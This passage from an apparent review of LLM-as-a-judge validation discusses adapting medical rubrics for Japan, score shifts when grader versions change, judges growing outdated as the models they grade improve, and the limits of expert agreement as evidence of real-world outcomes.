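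In one case, about acute chest pain, the translated rubric gave 9 points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number, and none of the models' 54 answers did. The adapted rubric changed the number to 119, which is used to call an ambulance in Japan, and 48 of the 54 answers met that criterion. One answer by Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 with the translated rubric and 0.84 with the adapted one.

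Every model lost the same 9 points over the foreign emergency number, so their ranking did not change. Across the whole benchmark, the adapted rubrics raised the average score by only 0.027.

The grader's validation only partly covers the translated rubrics, because physicians marked answers against the adapted criteria, and only 240 of those have the same wording in the translation. The physicians also reviewed the criteria in the same session, so they may have understood them better than an independent panel would.

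Criteria can also go out of date. Hisada and colleagues mention Japan's 2025 guidelines on high blood pressure and its policy on catch-up HPV vaccination as examples of rules that a rubric must be updated to match.

### New versions of graders and models

A grader can change even if its rubric stays the same. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had three open models and their next versions score the same machine-learning research proposals. The table shows how the average score changed, in standard deviations, and how many of the proposals in the old version's top 30% fell out of the new version's top 30%. If the new version had chosen at random, about 70% of them would have fallen out.

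| Replacement | Change in average score | Top proposals that lost their place |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (not significant) | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

The results contradict what Zhang and Yang describe as a common assumption, that newer graders are stricter. The new Mistral had the most serious failure, giving 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, so a person who read only the explanations might not have noticed the problem. It didn't have this problem when it scored code reviews.

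Some of the other changes may have been improvements. The new versions of Qwen and Gemma separated clean proposals from flawed ones better than the old versions did, on a set chosen to include both. Ordinary variation between runs probably also explains some of the changes.

Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new version with about 200 calls on such a set before relying on it. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, rescaling them is enough. If the order has changed, researchers need to score everything again, and if the new version gives nearly every item the same score, they should not use it. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends keeping the grader on a fixed version and repeating the full validation before any update.

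Users of an online service may not know that the grader has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the grader regularly re-score a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. Because these items stay the same, a shift in their marks means the grader has changed. If only the marks on new outputs shift, the system that produced those outputs is more likely the cause.

A grader that never changes can also become less accurate as the models it marks improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tuned graders on answers from older or smaller models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. They then tested the graders on answers from models that solved 42% to 50%. In each test, the grader had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer by the same model.

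All the tuned graders did worse on the stronger models' answers. Tuning them on those answers improved them, so the old training data was part of the problem, though better models may also make less obvious mistakes. This result is more reliable than most in this field because the problems had known solutions, so the graders could be checked without an expert's opinion. Graders tuned on physicians' marks, such as PrecepTron, may also do worse as the models they grade improve.

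*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of how language models handle risk prediction, repeated its validation when the researchers wanted to use the same grader on five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They selected 105 of the new models' answers before the grader had marked any, and compared its marks with their own. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Sonnet 5 in the study, they collected another sample.

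Agreement remained high on whether an answer used the right target for its predictions. It was also high on two other questions, but kappa was low for those because nearly all the answers had the same label.

The questions users ask can also change, and researchers may revise the grader's prompt in response. *PromptOps* (2026) warns that a revision can fix known errors but create new ones on cases the grader used to mark correctly. A repeat validation should therefore include old cases as well as those that prompted the revision.

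Some teams validate their graders continuously. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), people labelled about 300 AI-written explanations every week. The grader stayed within the range set by human raters throughout a large online test, so the team never had to re-tune it. But that range widened whenever the raters disagreed more, which made the check easier to pass on the most difficult samples. The weekly reviews also found recurring failures that the agreement scores didn't reveal.

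### Marks and real outcomes

The medical validations described above compared graders' marks with physicians' marks, not with the health of patients who followed the advice. An expert who approves an answer is predicting that it will be useful, and can be wrong. Hisada and colleagues state that nobody should use scores on their benchmark to justify letting a model work autonomously with patients.

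Agreement with experts, even when it is close, reveals surprisingly little about outcomes. Let $r_{ge}$ be the correlation between the grader's scores and the experts', and $r_{eo}$ the correlation between the experts' scores and the outcome. The correlation between the grader's scores and the outcome can then lie anywhere in the range

$$r_{ge}\,r_{eo} \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_{ge}^2)(1 - r_{eo}^2)}$$

If $r_{ge}$ is 0.8 and $r_{eo}$ is 0.5, the grader's correlation with the outcome can be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. It would be 0.40 if the grader's differences from the experts were unrelated to the outcome, but only outcome data can show whether they are.

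Such data are easier to get in research than in medicine, because researchers can run the code. In one setup, o1 scored 43.4% on PaperBench Code-Dev, which marks only the code, and 24.4% on the full benchmark. Starace and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between o1's scores on the two, so the code-only scores explained less than a quarter of the variation in the full scores. The correlation between marks for code and successful replication may be weaker still, because the full score also includes marks for code.

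Kuroki and colleagues found something similar in chemistry. Clearer instructions raised the marks for the agents' written predictions but did not help the agents find the right mechanism more often.

The medical equivalent would be a study that records what patients do after reading an answer and how they fare. It would be slow and expensive, and detecting rare harms would take a very large number of patients.

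### When a ranking is enough

A validation needs to support how people use the marks, and many users of automated graders could say they only want to rank models. A ranking doesn't require every mark to be right or every high-scoring answer to be safe. The Japanese comparison supports this view, since the top two and bottom three models kept their places even under rubrics with foreign emergency numbers.

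An imperfect grader can still rank models correctly if its errors affect all the models about equally and the differences between the models are large compared with any remaining error. Training a model on rubric marks can make the errors unequal. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the order of two models, one before training and one after, reversed when the panel stopped using the rubric. A rubric-based benchmark may therefore overrate models trained on similar rubrics. Before trusting a ranking that includes both these models and others, researchers should have experts compare some of their answers without a rubric.

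A ranking also requires the same grader for every model. If a leaderboard uses a new version of its grader only for new models, a change in leniency will look like a difference between the models. Regrading the old answers with the new version solves this, provided that it still distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The new Mistral could not have ranked the proposals usefully.

People also tend to find new uses for a grader's marks. A company might choose a model for its ranking, then use the same grader and rubric to check each reply before a patient sees it. Validating the grader for ranking doesn't justify this second use. A rubric that doesn't recognise 119 as an emergency number barely affects a ranking, but a filter using it could block correct advice to call an ambulance.
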